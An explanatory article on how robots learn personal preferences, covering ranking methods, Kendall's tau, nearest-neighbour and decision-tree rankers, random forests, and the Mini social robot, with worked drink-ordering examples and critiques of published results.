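# How robots learn personal preferences: classifiers, rankings and preferences that carry over to new situations

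## What it means for a robot to learn a preference

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that trains models to predict what a person will like from records of what people chose, rated, ranked or said. A robot needs such a model whenever there are several acceptable ways to do a job and the person it serves cares which one it uses. For example, the person may care where the mugs go in the cupboard, how close the robot's arm passes to a guest, or what it pours at breakfast.

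A robot in a shared house can bring residents coffee, tea, juice or water. One resident, Ines, wants coffee at eight in the morning, water in the afternoon and tea at night. Another resident wants juice until noon and never drinks coffee. The drinks are the *items*, the options the robot chooses among. For another robot, the items might be shelves, games or arm movements. The *context* is the circumstances of a choice that can change which item a person prefers. It includes the hour and who is present, since Ines may drink something else when her mother visits. A learning method takes *features* as input. These are measured properties of the user, the item or the situation, such as Ines's age, the temperature of the drink or the hour. A *preference* is a person's liking for one acceptable option over another.

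### Preferences and requirements

The word "acceptable" in that definition separates what a person likes from what the task demands. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) formalize this distinction in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*. Each request comes with a set of candidate actions. The correct ones satisfy what the request explicitly asks for, and the preferred action is the correct one that also fits the user's unstated tastes. If someone asks for a drink to go with a sandwich, iced green tea, water and coffee are all correct, but a biscuit is wrong whatever the person's tastes.

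Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, make the same distinction in planning terms. A robot that helps a cook must pass the ingredients the recipe needs, which is a hard constraint. How often it opens the cupboards along the way is a soft constraint, which the cook would like satisfied but does not require. They object to the common practice of combining both into one score, which could in principle let a robot make up for a missing ingredient by being very tidy.

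A benchmark can score task success and preference satisfaction separately. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robot arms. For the task "put the mug on the table", its preferences include keeping clear of one area of the table, turning the handle outward and choosing a coaster to protect the surface. None of these changes the goal, so a run that puts the mug on the table with the handle pointing the wrong way succeeds at the task but fails the preference.

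In a real home, it can be harder to tell a preference from a requirement. Ines may skip caffeine at night because she sleeps a little better without it, which is a preference, or because her doctor has forbidden it, which makes it a requirement. If a robot learns the doctor's rule from examples as just a tendency, it has mistaken a requirement for a preference. Narcomey and colleagues assume that the robot already has the hard constraints, so it learns only the soft ones. That assumption works in a simulator, but at home someone has to tell the robot what the doctor has forbidden.

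### Learning about one person

A robot can suit its user without having learned anything about her. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes customisation, adaptation and personalisation. In customisation, the user changes a setting by hand, as when Ines opens a menu and sets her evening drink to tea. In adaptation, the robot responds to the situation, or to what people in general like, without a model of any individual. For example, it might offer everybody a hot drink on a cold morning. In personalisation, the robot infers something about one individual, such as that Ines drinks coffee only before noon, keeps it in a user model and revises that model over time.

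Andriella and colleagues treat these as regions on a continuum, and real systems mix them, but the difference still matters. Customisation needs no learning, but it covers only the settings a designer provided, and those stay the same until the user changes them. Personalisation doesn't require the user to change settings herself, but it relies on guesses that may be wrong.

### What the robot has to go on

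The easiest evidence to collect is a log of past choices. Irfan, Hellou and Belpaeme (2021), in *Coffee With a Hint of Data*, built a set of simulated conversations in which a robot barista recognises a returning customer and suggests her most common order, or the most recent one if there is a tie. Such a log records what people took but not what they turned down. It can also be misleading, because if the coffee had run out, Ines's cup of tea is no evidence that she prefers tea to coffee.

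Ratings cover options the person did not take, but people rate the same action differently, and each person gives few ratings. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, used a dataset in which 444 people judged how appropriate it would be for a robot to vacuum, carry drinks or start a conversation in various living-room scenes. On average, each person gave about 21 annotations and each scene had about three. Researchers usually average ratings across people. If Ines scores an action 5 and her neighbour scores it 1, the average of 3 describes neither of them, so Ozbey and colleagues predict a separate score for each person.

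A robot can also learn preferences from how a person has arranged their shelves. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 online workers each arrange six sets of household objects in one setting, such as a pantry or a fridge. In the fridge setting, each person's arrangements resembled one another less than arrangements that followed fixed sorting rules did. People are flexible about where they put things, so a method that infers a rule from every placement will find rules that nobody holds. Robots can also learn by watching someone work. The overview in *PARAssist* (2026) includes a robot that modelled a user's preferred order of steps while the user did their share of a joint task, such as making pizza.

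Comparisons take less effort. The robot shows two ways of doing a job and the person picks one, but the reason for the choice can be unclear. In an example from Narcomey and colleagues, the robot closes the cupboards and puts out the snacks before the dishes in one run, and leaves the cupboards open and puts out the dishes first in the other. A person who picks the first run may care about the cupboards, the order of the snacks and dishes, or both, so their model predicts a probability for each possible preference.

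In a correction, the person changes what the robot is doing. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models this as the robot's original behaviour paired with the change the person made to it. Lastly, a conversation takes up the person's time but can settle many future cases at once. One participant in Hyk and Saisubramanian's user study wanted drinks "always" cold and no caffeine after 2 pm, and those two answers cover any drink at any hour.

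*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) puts comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and language into one mathematical form. It treats each as a choice from the set of things the person could have done. The person is more likely to choose options that score higher on their *reward function*, a formula that gives higher scores to options they prefer. The set has two options in a comparison, and in a demonstration it includes every motion the person might have shown. When the coffee pot was empty, coffee was not in the set, so the robot can't learn anything about the person's preference for coffee from their choice of tea.

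### Predicting a choice, an order or a score

A robot can use this evidence to answer questions of different difficulty. *Classification* predicts one choice, such as coffee for Ines at eight in the morning. That is enough for many robots, but it doesn't identify a second choice if the coffee runs out.

*Label ranking* predicts an order over a fixed, finite list, such as coffee, tea, juice and water. *Random Forest for Label Ranking* (2016) describes it as a natural extension of classification. With four drinks, a classification problem has four possible answers and a label ranking problem has 24. Hüllermeier and Słowiński (2024), in *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding*, explain one way to produce a ranking from classifiers, which is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for every pair of items and combine their votes. Four drinks make six pairs. A single logged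 choice of coffee, with all four drinks on offer, settles only the three pairs that include coffee and gives no information about how tea, juice and water compare.

An *object ranking* method scores any item from the item's own features and then sorts by score. Hüllermeier and Słowiński use wine to contrast this with label ranking. A label ranker orders four named wines according to the time of day and the meal, but it uses no information about the wines beyond their names. An object ranker uses features of each wine, such as acidity and density, so it can order wines that were never in its training data.

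For the drinks, suppose that Ines's morning taste is worth 1 point for a hot drink, 2 points times the caffeine content (with coffee as 1) and half a point for sweetness. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is how a simple scoring formula works:

| Drink | Hot | Caffeine | Sweet | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Tea | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Hot chocolate | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.7 |
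| Juice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Object ranking gives hot chocolate a sensible place between tea and juice even though it was not on the original list, whereas a label ranker could not rank it at all. However, as Hüllermeier and Słowiński point out, standard object ranking takes the context as fixed. These weights describe Ines's preferences in the morning, so they would still put coffee first at ten at night. A drinks robot needs a method that combines features of the items with features of the context, and some methods do this.

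### Scoring a predicted order

A predicted choice is right or wrong. A predicted order can be nearly right, and the usual measure of how nearly is *Kendall's tau*. Take every pair of items and check whether the true and the predicted order agree on which of the two comes first. For *k* items without ties, with *C* pairs in agreement and *D* in disagreement, *Preference rules for label ranking* (2019) gives the formula as

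$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{k(k-1)/2}$$

The denominator is the number of pairs, so tau ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

Say Ines's true order is coffee, tea, juice, water and the robot predicts tea, coffee, juice, water. Of the six pairs of drinks, five are in the same order in both lists and one, coffee and tea, is reversed. So tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Tau treats all positions alike, and Hüllermeier and Słowiński note that this can be a disadvantage when the top of the list matters most. The top position matters a great deal for a robot that carries one cup. With the prediction above, which scores 0.67, the robot brings Ines the wrong drink. With the prediction coffee, water, juice, tea, it brings her the right one, even though three pairs are right and three are wrong, which makes tau 0. A high average tau is therefore good evidence that a method has learned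 someone's overall ranking, but weaker evidence that the person will be happy with the drink the robot brings.

### Testing on people, items and contexts left out of training

Any of these scores means little if it is measured on the data the method learned from. A program that stores all the orders in the log and looks them up will reproduce the log perfectly without learning anything that helps predict tomorrow's orders. A nearest-neighbour predictor, which copies the outcome of the most similar stored case, has the same advantage, because the stored case most similar to a training example is that example itself. Hüllermeier and Słowiński explain that, more generally, a sufficiently flexible model can fit its training data almost without error, including accidents and noise, and then do badly on new data, which is called *over-fitting*.

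The remedy is to test on cases held back from training. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth and repeats until each part has been used for testing. *A Structured Prediction Approach for Label Ranking* (2018) reports mean tau from five rounds of this procedure.

Holding back cases at random is not always enough. If the researcher shuffles a year of drink orders and keeps a tenth for testing, nearly every test order involves a resident, a drink and an hour that also occur in the training data. The result shows how well the robot predicts orders similar to those it was trained on. There are three harder tests, and a method can pass one and fail another.

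**A new user.** Somebody moves into the house, and the robot has to serve a person whose orders played no part in training.

**A new item.** The kitchen starts to stock hot chocolate.

**A new context.** All the logged orders are from the daytime, but Ines now asks for a drink at ten at night, or when her mother is at the table.

*Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026) defines a test on new users or new items as one in which none of them appear in the training data. A new item comes with a description of its features, and a new user comes with a short history of choices. Predicting what a new user will want is much easier with even two earlier choices than with none. Andriella and colleagues warn that a system with so little information may fall back on stereotypes. It might, for instance, bring tea to every older resident.

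Irfan and colleagues' robot barista shows how much the choice of test can matter. On ordinary ordering conversations, with the same 100 customers in training and test, their best dialogue model gave the correct reply 99.85% of the time on the full task. When the robot also had to recall each customer's usual order, no model reached the level they considered good enough for real use, about 90%. All but one did substantially worse when every test customer was new than when the test mixed new and old customers. A separate test used drinks and snacks absent from training, but it also changed the customers, so either change could explain a poor score. For some models, the new words had also entered the vocabulary during training, and Irfan and colleagues advise caution with those results.

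Ramachandruni and Chernova come closer to isolating the context. In both of their main tests, the method was not trained on the people it is tested on, but it can use other arrangements by the same person. One test uses familiar kinds of furniture, and the other uses an entire category held out of training, such as all the settings that mix different types of surface. ConSOR, a trained method that works from the objects already in place, matched the person's placement for 37% of objects in the familiar settings and 31% in the new category. Two of the seven methods have no score on the new category because they work only in the setting they were trained on.

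## Predicting choices with nearest neighbours and decision trees

A robot that has logged Ines's orders for a few weeks can use the *k-nearest neighbours* method to predict her next one, by looking up what she chose in similar situations. It can also build a *decision tree* from the log, a sequence of questions such as "Is it before noon?" with a drink at the end of each branch. Both methods normally predict a single choice, but researchers have adapted them to predict a whole ranking.

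### Looking up similar situations

The nearest-neighbour method has no training stage. The robot stores each past choice as a row with the features of the situation and the drink Ines took. In a new situation, it measures the distance to every stored row, picks the *k* closest and predicts the most common drink among them.

A feature can dominate the distance merely because its numbers are larger. Suppose the log records the hour and the minutes since Ines's previous drink. It is now nine in the morning, and she last drank something 100 minutes ago. One stored row has coffee at ten in the morning after a gap of 130 minutes, and another has tea at nine in the evening after 105 minutes. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, which squares the difference in each feature, adds the squares and takes the square root. On the raw numbers, the coffee row is about 30 away and the tea row only 13.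 The difference in minutes outweighs the difference in hours, so the robot would treat an evening drink as the better guide to Ines's morning.

Scaling the features first fixes this, for example by dividing each difference by the range of that feature in the log. If the log covers 15 hours of the day and gaps of up to 300 minutes, the coffee row is now 0.12 away and the tea row 0.80. Scaling makes the units comparable, but it doesn't check how much each feature should matter. If the log records a visit from Ines's mother as 0 or 1, her arrival counts for as much as the whole 15 hours between early morning and late evening.

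The prediction also depends on *k*. With *k* = 1, the robot copies a single row, so it can repeat a choice Ines made on one unusual morning. If *k* equals the number of rows in the log, the robot predicts her most common drink at every hour, which is roughly what Irfan and colleagues' robot barista did. Developers usually try several values of *k* in cross-validation and keep the one that predicts best.

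Cheng, Hühn and Hüllermeier (2009), in *Decision Tree and Instance-Based Learning for Label Ranking*, based a method for predicting rankings on this combination of scaled features, Euclidean distance and cross-validated *k*. They found that it worked better when closer neighbours counted for more, with weights falling from 1 for the nearest neighbour to 0 for the *k*-th.

### Merging the neighbours' rankings

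Suppose now that each row holds Ines's full order of three drinks, and that the three nearest rows are these:

- coffee, tea, juice
- tea, coffee, juice
- coffee, juice, tea

*Borda counting* merges them by assigning points. In each row, the last drink gets 0 points, the middle one 1 and the top one 2. Coffee gets 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 points, tea 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and juice 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, so the predicted order is coffee, tea, juice. Cheng and colleagues give every drink one more point per row, which raises the totals to 8, 6 and 4 but doesn't change the order.

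Cheng and colleagues want the order that disagrees with the neighbours on the fewest pairs of items, the same count that underlies Kendall's tau. Here coffee, tea, juice disagrees with the three rows on 0, 1 and 1 pairs, and no other order has a total below two. A robot could check all 24 orders of four drinks, but 16 items have about 21 trillion orders, and no known fast method always finds the best one. Borda counting is a shortcut that minimises the squared differences in position instead. Its result is usually close enough, and it requires only addition and a sort.

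The neighbours can also show how far to trust the merged order. Cheng and colleagues assume that rankings scatter around a central order *π* according to the Mallows model, in which a ranking *σ* has probability

$$P(\sigma) = \frac{e^{-\theta D(\sigma,\pi)}}{\varphi(\theta)}$$

Here *D* is the number of pairs on which *σ* and *π* disagree, and *φ* is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When *θ* is 0, every order is equally likely. As *θ* grows, the probability concentrates on the central order. The method estimates *θ* from the neighbours' average disagreement with the merged order. In the example that average is two thirds of a pair, so *θ* is about 1.04. The order coffee, tea, juice then has a probability of about one half, compared with one sixth if Ines's rankings followed no pattern. Cheng and colleagues say that *θ* correlated very highly with prediction accuracy, but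 they give no figures.

Real logs rarely contain complete rankings. If a row records only that Ines ranks coffee above juice, the method starts by giving coffee 2.67 points, juice 1.33 and tea, which is missing from the row, 2. It then merges the rows into one ranking, uses that ranking to fill the gaps in each row, and repeats both steps until the ranking stops changing. Rows with gaps carry less weight.

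This works for rows that rank some of the items and leave out the others. An ordinary log entry puts the chosen drink above the others without ordering those, which the format cannot represent. If the robot stores a choice of coffee as a ranking that contains only coffee, the formula gives 2 points to coffee and 2 to each of the missing drinks, so the entry has no effect. The plain vote works better for a robot whose log holds only single choices.

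In *A Nearest Neighbor Approach to Label Ranking based on Generalized Labelwise Loss Minimization*, Cheng and Hüllermeier later divided the problem by item. They trained one nearest-neighbour model for each item to predict that item's position in the ranking.

### How a decision tree chooses its questions

A decision tree starts with the whole log in one group and looks for the question that best separates the choices. To compare questions, the learning program needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is *Gini impurity*:

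$$G = 1 - \sum_c p_c^2$$

where *p_c* is the share of the group that chose item *c*. It equals the chance that two random draws from the group, with the first put back before the second, give different items. A group in which everyone chose the same thing has an impurity of 0.

A log of ten choices, six coffee and four juice, has an impurity of 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. All five morning choices are coffee, so the morning group has an impurity of 0. The five afternoon choices are one coffee and four juice, so that group has an impurity of 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32. Each group holds half the log, so splitting by time of day lowers the weighted average impurity to 0.16.

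The program computes the same figure for every other possible question. Suppose the log also records whether Ines was alone. She was alone for six of the ten choices, and chose coffee four times and juice twice. She was in company for the other four, and chose each drink twice.

| Question | If yes | If no | Gini after the split | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it morning? | 5 coffee | 1 coffee, 4 juice | 0.16 | 0.61 bits |
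| Is Ines alone? | 4 coffee, 2 juice | 2 coffee, 2 juice | 0.47 | 0.02 bits |

Splitting by company hardly reduces the impurity, so the tree splits by time of day first. The program then treats each of the two groups as a new log and repeats the search. For numerical features, it tries different thresholds, such as 11 or 12 for the hour.

The last column of the table shows the other common measure. *Information gain* is the drop in *entropy*, where the entropy of a group is

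$$E = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Like impurity, entropy is 0 for a group with only one kind of item and highest for an even mixture. The whole log has an entropy of 0.97 bits. After the morning question, the weighted average is 0.36, so the gain is 0.61. The same question often scores best on both measures, as it does here.

Without a stopping rule, the program would keep splitting the afternoon group until it had isolated the single coffee, perhaps with the question "Is it Tuesday?" That rule fits the log perfectly, but the link to Tuesday is probably a coincidence. Designers therefore stop the tree early, for instance at a maximum depth, or remove weak branches afterwards.

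A decision tree that predicts rankings has to hold an order instead of one drink at the end of each branch, called a *leaf*. The morning leaf might hold coffee, tea, juice, and the afternoon leaf the reverse. Cheng and colleagues build such a tree with the Mallows model from their nearest-neighbour method. Each possible question splits the rankings into two groups. The program merges the rankings in each group and estimates *θ* for it, then chooses the question with the highest weighted average of *θ*, since a high *θ* means that the rankings in a group agree. It stops splitting when all the rankings in a group are consistent, or when too little ranking information remains. If nobody in the afternoon group ranked tea, that leaf holds an incomplete order, and the method fills in tea's position from the larger group one step up the tree.

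### Testing both methods on rankings

Cheng and colleagues tested the two methods on 16 datasets, with 3 to 16 items to rank and from a few hundred to more than 70,000 cases. No ready-made benchmark existed, so they made rankings from ordinary classification and regression data, not from anyone's preferences. For eight datasets, they trained a simple probabilistic classifier and ranked the possible answers by the probability it gave them. In the iris data, for example, they ranked three species from most to least likely for each flower. For the other eight, they removed several numerical measurements from each case, put them on a common scale and ranked them by size.

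The comparison method, constraint classification, learns a linear scoring formula for each item. The table gives Kendall's tau for four of the datasets with complete rankings. The bottom row gives each method's average placing over all 16, where 1 would mean it always came first.

| Dataset | Linear formulas | Nearest neighbours | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.836 | 0.966 | 0.947 |
| Vowel | 0.623 | 0.900 | 0.794 |
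| Housing | 0.660 | 0.745 | 0.797 |
| Wisconsin | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.343 |
| Average placing | 2.25 | 1.44 | 2.31 |

Nearest neighbours did significantly better than both the decision tree and the linear formulas, at the rather lenient 10% level. The other two did about equally well. Cheng and colleagues think the local methods benefit from their flexibility, because a linear formula can't represent a complicated pattern however much data it gets.

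The nearest-neighbour method scores much higher when the rankings come from a classifier. Its tau averages about 0.92 on the eight datasets of that kind and about 0.62 on the eight that rank hidden measurements, including 0.248 on body fat. A classifier's output follows the features closely by construction, so the higher average is a poor guide to how well a robot would rank one person's drinks. The lower average doesn't predict that either, but it shows how far performance can fall when the features only partly determine the order.

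Cheng and colleagues then deleted items at random from the training rankings. With 30% of the items missing, nearest neighbours still beat the tree. With 60% missing, the methods no longer differed significantly, and the linear formulas had the best average placing. The flexible methods made good use of extra information but lost more when it was removed. This matters for a household robot because the log of a new resident is short and full of gaps.

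A ranking tree could in principle need far more leaves than a tree that predicts only the top item. In 12 of the 16 datasets it had at most two and a half times as many, and in four of those 12 it had fewer. Cheng and colleagues see no dramatic difference in size. That is fair for most of the datasets, but on one set of handwritten digits the ranking tree was 6.2 times as large, and few residents would want to read a tree of that size.

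### A forest that finds the neighbours

A single tree can change a lot when a few rows of the log change. A *random forest* reduces this problem by combining many trees, each trained on a random part of the data. In *Random Forest for Label Ranking*, Zhou and Qiu use the trees to find the nearest neighbours.

The program grows 50 trees. For each one, it draws a new training set from the log, the same size as the original but with replacement, so some rows appear more than once and others not at all. At each split, it considers only a few features chosen at random, such as four when there are nine, and picks the question with the highest information gain. To simplify the calculation, it treats only the top item of each ranking as the class. Treating every distinct ranking as its own class would give 24 classes for four drinks and over three million for ten. Each branch stops growing after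 eight questions, or earlier if the top items in its group are nearly all the same.

To make a prediction, the robot would pass the new situation down all 50 trees. In each tree, the situation reaches a leaf that holds some stored cases, which are its neighbours. Borda counting merges their rankings into one order for that tree, and a second round of Borda counting merges the 50 orders into the final prediction. Two situations count as similar if they reach the same leaves, so a feature that no tree splits on has no effect on similarity, whereas Euclidean distance includes every feature in the log.

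Zhou and Qiu compared the forest with published results for 11 other methods on the same family of datasets. With complete rankings, the forest had the best average placing, 3.73, but the difference was statistically significant for only three of them, including Cheng and colleagues' single tree. With 60% of the items missing, the forest's average placing among ten methods was 2.56, significantly better than the single tree's 7.31 and the 7.66 of Cheng and colleagues' nearest-neighbour method.

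Much of the benefit seems to come just from combining trees. A simpler method, which trains Cheng and colleagues' tree on many random resamples of the data and merges the results, had an average placing of 2.63 in the same test, almost level with the forest. Zhou and Qiu's own experiments on four datasets support this, since accuracy rose as the forest grew from one tree to ten and then stayed about the same up to 75.

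Another of Zhou and Qiu's comparisons, for which they ran some of the rival methods themselves with a public software package, is harder to trust. On a dataset about authorship, their run of a nearest-neighbour ranker got a tau between −0.2 and −0.34, depending on *k*, which is worse than guessing. The published figure, which they reprint a few pages later, is 0.936. On two other datasets, their runs gave a perfect 1.000 where the published values are 0.841 and 0.950. They describe the differences between their runs and the published results as slight, but the differences for the nearest-neighbour method are large, so the comparison with published figures is the better evidence.

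A forest is also harder to understand than a single small tree. Zhou and Qiu list ease of understanding among a forest's advantages, but nobody can follow 50 trees and two rounds of vote counting in their head. The social robot Mini, which uses random forests to predict which activities a new user will like, has the same drawback.

### A tree learner in a robot house

In *Teach Me–Show Me*, Saunders, Syrdal and colleagues (2016) applied a decision-tree learner to what people did in a home. The University of Hertfordshire team put a Care-O-bot 3, a commercially available service robot, in an ordinary three-bedroom house with about 50 sensors, which detected, for example, whether the fridge was open, a tap was running or somebody was in bed. They chose C5.0, a successor to the decision-tree program C4.5, partly because it can write its trees as if-then rules that people can read.

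In this house, C5.0 predicted what the resident was doing, such as preparing food or watching television, rather than the resident's preferences. A robot often needs to know the current activity before it can apply a preference. For example, it can't follow an instruction to bring coffee while Ines cooks unless it can tell that she is cooking.

The main test used recordings of 14 people from an earlier study. Each person spent about 45 minutes on household tasks that an experimenter suggested, and about 45 minutes in a second session where they could do any of the tasks or none. An observer labelled the activities from video. Saunders and colleagues trained C5.0 on the first sessions and tested it on the second. They used boosting, which trains a series of trees and gives more weight to the cases that earlier trees got wrong.

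The paper reports the results for four activities as curves of correct detections against false alarms, and concludes that the approach can recognise activities in the house. It gives no single accuracy figure for C5.0. The accuracy above 80% that it mentions is for rules the earlier researchers wrote by hand for the same recordings. The same 14 people appear in both sessions, in the same house, so the test doesn't show whether the approach works for a new user or in a new home.

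A real resident has no observer to label the video, so in the "Show Me" part of the system, the resident types a name for an activity and presses one button before doing it and another afterwards. C5.0 learns rules from the sensor readings between the two presses. In one example, with the microwave on and the kettle off, the system put "Preparing Food" at 80% and "Preparing Hot Drink" at 0%. It treats an activity as under way once its figure passes 50%. Only three people tried this part, women aged 58 to 66 who looked after an elderly relative. They found it fairly easy to use, but three people are too few to establish that it is.

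Users set their preferences in a separate part of the system called "Teach Me". A resident could use its menus to tell the robot, for example, to come to the sofa and suggest some exercise whenever she had been sitting there for more than 30 minutes. This is customisation in Andriella and colleagues' sense, though it relies on a learned activity detector. All 20 people who tried "Teach Me" thought they could teach the robot this way, but the older ones rated the system harder to use. Saunders and colleagues suggest that, for now, it may suit carers and relatives better than elderly residents.

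### Short logs, extra features and unfamiliar situations

With either method, a robot can learn from ten orders that Ines chooses different drinks in the morning and afternoon, provided that the difference is as clear as in the log above. A nearest-neighbour robot adds each new order to its log and can use it immediately. It can also justify a suggestion by pointing to past cases, such as the coffee Ines had on the last three mornings. A small decision tree gives her a rule that she can read and correct, such as coffee before noon and juice after.

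Both methods work less well when the log is short. A robot that uses five neighbours from a log of ten orders relies on half of everything Ines has ever ordered, including orders from quite different times of day. A tree has a similar problem because every question divides the log. Three questions can split ten orders into eight groups, most of which will hold one order or none.

Irrelevant features do more harm to nearest neighbours than to trees. Suppose the log contains the hour and ten sensor readings that have nothing to do with drinks, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. A gap of six hours, out of a range of 15, adds 0.16 to the squared distance. If the readings vary evenly over their range, the ten together add about 1.7 on average, and this sum typically varies by about 0.6 between pairs of rows. The sensor readings therefore largely determine which rows count as neighbours. Cheng and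 colleagues suggest that weighting the features would help, but the robot then has to learn the weights as well.

A decision tree can leave out features that don't help predict the choice. Fotakis, Kalavasis and Psaroudaki (2022) analyse this advantage mathematically in *Label Ranking through Nonparametric Regression*. They assume that each item has a hidden score that depends on only a few of the features. The number of examples sufficient to learn the rankings then grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, so going from 50 features to 100 adds little to it. But it grows very steeply with the number of features that matter. If Ines's choice depends on the hour, the weather, who she is with and how she slept, a tree may need far more orders than she will place in a year.

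The proof covers yes-or-no features and complete rankings without noise. Choices in a kitchen are less consistent, because people sometimes want a change. For noisy rankings, Fotakis and colleagues prove how many examples are enough under certain conditions, but only for a method that combines a separate classifier for each pair of items. They tested trees and forests on noisy rankings only in experiments, where forests and shallow trees performed well despite the noise.

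The proof for trees also assumes, roughly, that a feature which barely improves the predictions early on will not improve them greatly later. Preferences can break this assumption. Suppose Ines drinks coffee when she is alone in the morning or in company in the afternoon, and juice otherwise, with equally many orders for each of the four combinations. Splitting the orders by time of day leaves both groups half coffee and half juice, and so does splitting them by company. Neither question lowers the impurity, so the program has no basis for choosing either, although the two together predict every order. Nearest neighbours can still predict the orders, as long as the log has some rows for each combination.

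Neither method can suggest hot chocolate before it appears in the log, a limit shared by every method that works from a closed list. An unfamiliar context is riskier because the robot still gets an answer. Suppose Ines comes into the kitchen at three in the morning, and the log covers only seven in the morning to ten at night. The tree checks whether it is before noon and predicts coffee. The nearest stored rows are from around seven, so the neighbours predict coffee too. *θ* does not detect the problem, since it measures how well the neighbours agree with one another, and all five are breakfast orders of coffee. The robot would have to check separately how far away the nearest row is, and offer nothing, or water, when that row is four hours away.

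## Mini, a social robot that predicts a new user's favourite activities

On the day Ines moves in, there is no log of her choices for a nearest-neighbour method or a decision tree to learn from. Mini, a desktop robot from the University Carlos III of Madrid designed to entertain older adults and assist in cognitive stimulation therapy, bases its first guess on what other people say they like. *An adaptive decision-making system supported on user preference predictions* (Maroto-Gómez, Castro-González and colleagues, 2022) describes how Mini chooses among its games, videos, songs and news items for a new user. The user answers questions about herself, and Mini predicts her tastes from those of people who gave similar answers.

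### A survey in place of a log

The team collected its training data through an online survey because the Covid-19 pandemic made it unsafe to do so in person. The survey produced 471 usable replies, each covering 21 features of the respondent. Nine describe the person's circumstances and habits, such as age, gender, education, occupation and how often they exercise. The other twelve are yes-or-no interests, such as sport, reading, cooking and music. Respondents also rated each of the robot's activities from 0 to 5.

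The team used these ratings to build a hierarchy of eight rankings. The top one orders three categories: games, information and multimedia. Each category has its own ranking, covering three kinds of game, six kinds of information (such as national news and the weather) and six kinds of multimedia. Four of the multimedia kinds also have their own rankings, covering three kinds of audiobook, four of photo, four of video and seven of music. The other two, jokes and sayings, are not divided further.

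One of the paper's examples is a 50-year-old unemployed woman who lives in a village and left education after primary school. The system predicts that she will like multimedia most, then information, then games. Within multimedia it ranks sayings first, so Mini would probably start by telling her a Spanish proverb. She listed music among her interests, and none of the features concerns proverbs, so this prediction comes entirely from the stated tastes of people with similar profiles.

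### A vote among pairs, or a forest trained on favourites

Maroto-Gómez and colleagues compared two ways of predicting the rankings, both built on random forests. *Ranking by pairwise comparison* is the method of voting among pairs that Hüllermeier and Słowiński describe, here with a random forest for each pair. For *m* items, that makes

$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

forests, which is 3 for the three categories and 21 for the seven music styles. Each forest casts one vote, for example for flamenco over classical music, and the item with the most votes goes first.

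In the top ranking, one forest compares games with multimedia, another games with information, and a third multimedia with information. If multimedia wins both its comparisons and information beats games, multimedia ranks first with two votes, information second with one, and games last with none. But the forests learn independently, so their results can conflict. If multimedia beats games, games beat information and information beats multimedia, each category has one vote and the method needs another way to break the tie.

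Zhou and Qiu's forest uses the *top label as class* method. This method needs only one forest, however long the list is, but it uses only the first-place label to choose how to split the data.

Pairwise comparison takes longer to train than top label as class. Maroto Gómez's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Decision-Making based on Biological Adaptive Processes for Intelligent Social Robots*, gives the times for each round of cross-validation. For music, pairwise comparison took about 27 seconds and top label as class about 6. For the three kinds of audiobook, they took about 4 and 2 seconds. Both the paper and the thesis call the growth in training time exponential, but the pairwise times rise in proportion to the number of forests, at roughly 1.2 or 1.3 seconds per forest. Doubling the length of a long list therefore multiplies the time by about four. That is manageable for a robot that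 can retrain overnight, as Maroto Gómez suggests.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The team tested both methods with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the folds by person, so every test person was a new user, though from the same survey population as the training data. The table shows the results with Gini impurity as the splitting measure. Information gain gave similar results.

| Ranking | Items | Pairs right, pairwise | Favourite right, top label | Tau, pairwise | Tau, top label |
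|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3 | 99% | 98% | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Information | 6 | 99% | 93% | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Multimedia | 6 | 99% | 92% | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Audiobooks | 3 | 87% | 88% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Categories | 3 | 86% | 73% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Photos | 4 | 81% | 75% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Videos | 4 | 71% | 62% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Music | 7 | 70% | 38% | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The two accuracy columns measure different things, although Maroto-Gómez and colleagues compare them directly and conclude that pairwise comparison classifies better. A pairwise forest chooses between two items, so a guess would be right half the time. The top-label forest picks one favourite from the whole list, and for music a guess would be right about 14% of the time. Its 38% accuracy is therefore not obviously worse than the pairwise 70%, and the two methods' tau values for music are almost equal.

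The pairwise accuracy also adds little information beyond tau. If 86.3% of pairs are right and 13.7% are wrong, tau should be about 0.863 − 0.137 = 0.726, which is the value reported for the three categories. The other pairwise rows closely follow the same pattern.

The tau scores only partly support the choice of pairwise comparison. It scores much higher than top label as class for games, information and multimedia, but the two methods differ by less than 0.01 in the other five rankings. Even where the gap is wide, top label as class usually finds the favourite, and for games it does so in 98% of cases. A robot that starts one activity at a time may gain little from ranking the lower places correctly.

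### Long lists don't explain the weak results

Music has the longest list (seven items) and the lowest tau (0.38), and Maroto-Gómez and colleagues suggest that the quality of the predictions depends strongly on the length of the ranking. The rest of the table doesn't fit this pattern. Tau is 0.98 for six kinds of information, but 0.73 for three kinds of audiobook and 0.40 for four kinds of video. One extra item could hardly explain the difference between 0.98 for information and 0.38 for music. Across the eight rankings, the correlation between length and pairwise tau is only about −0.1.

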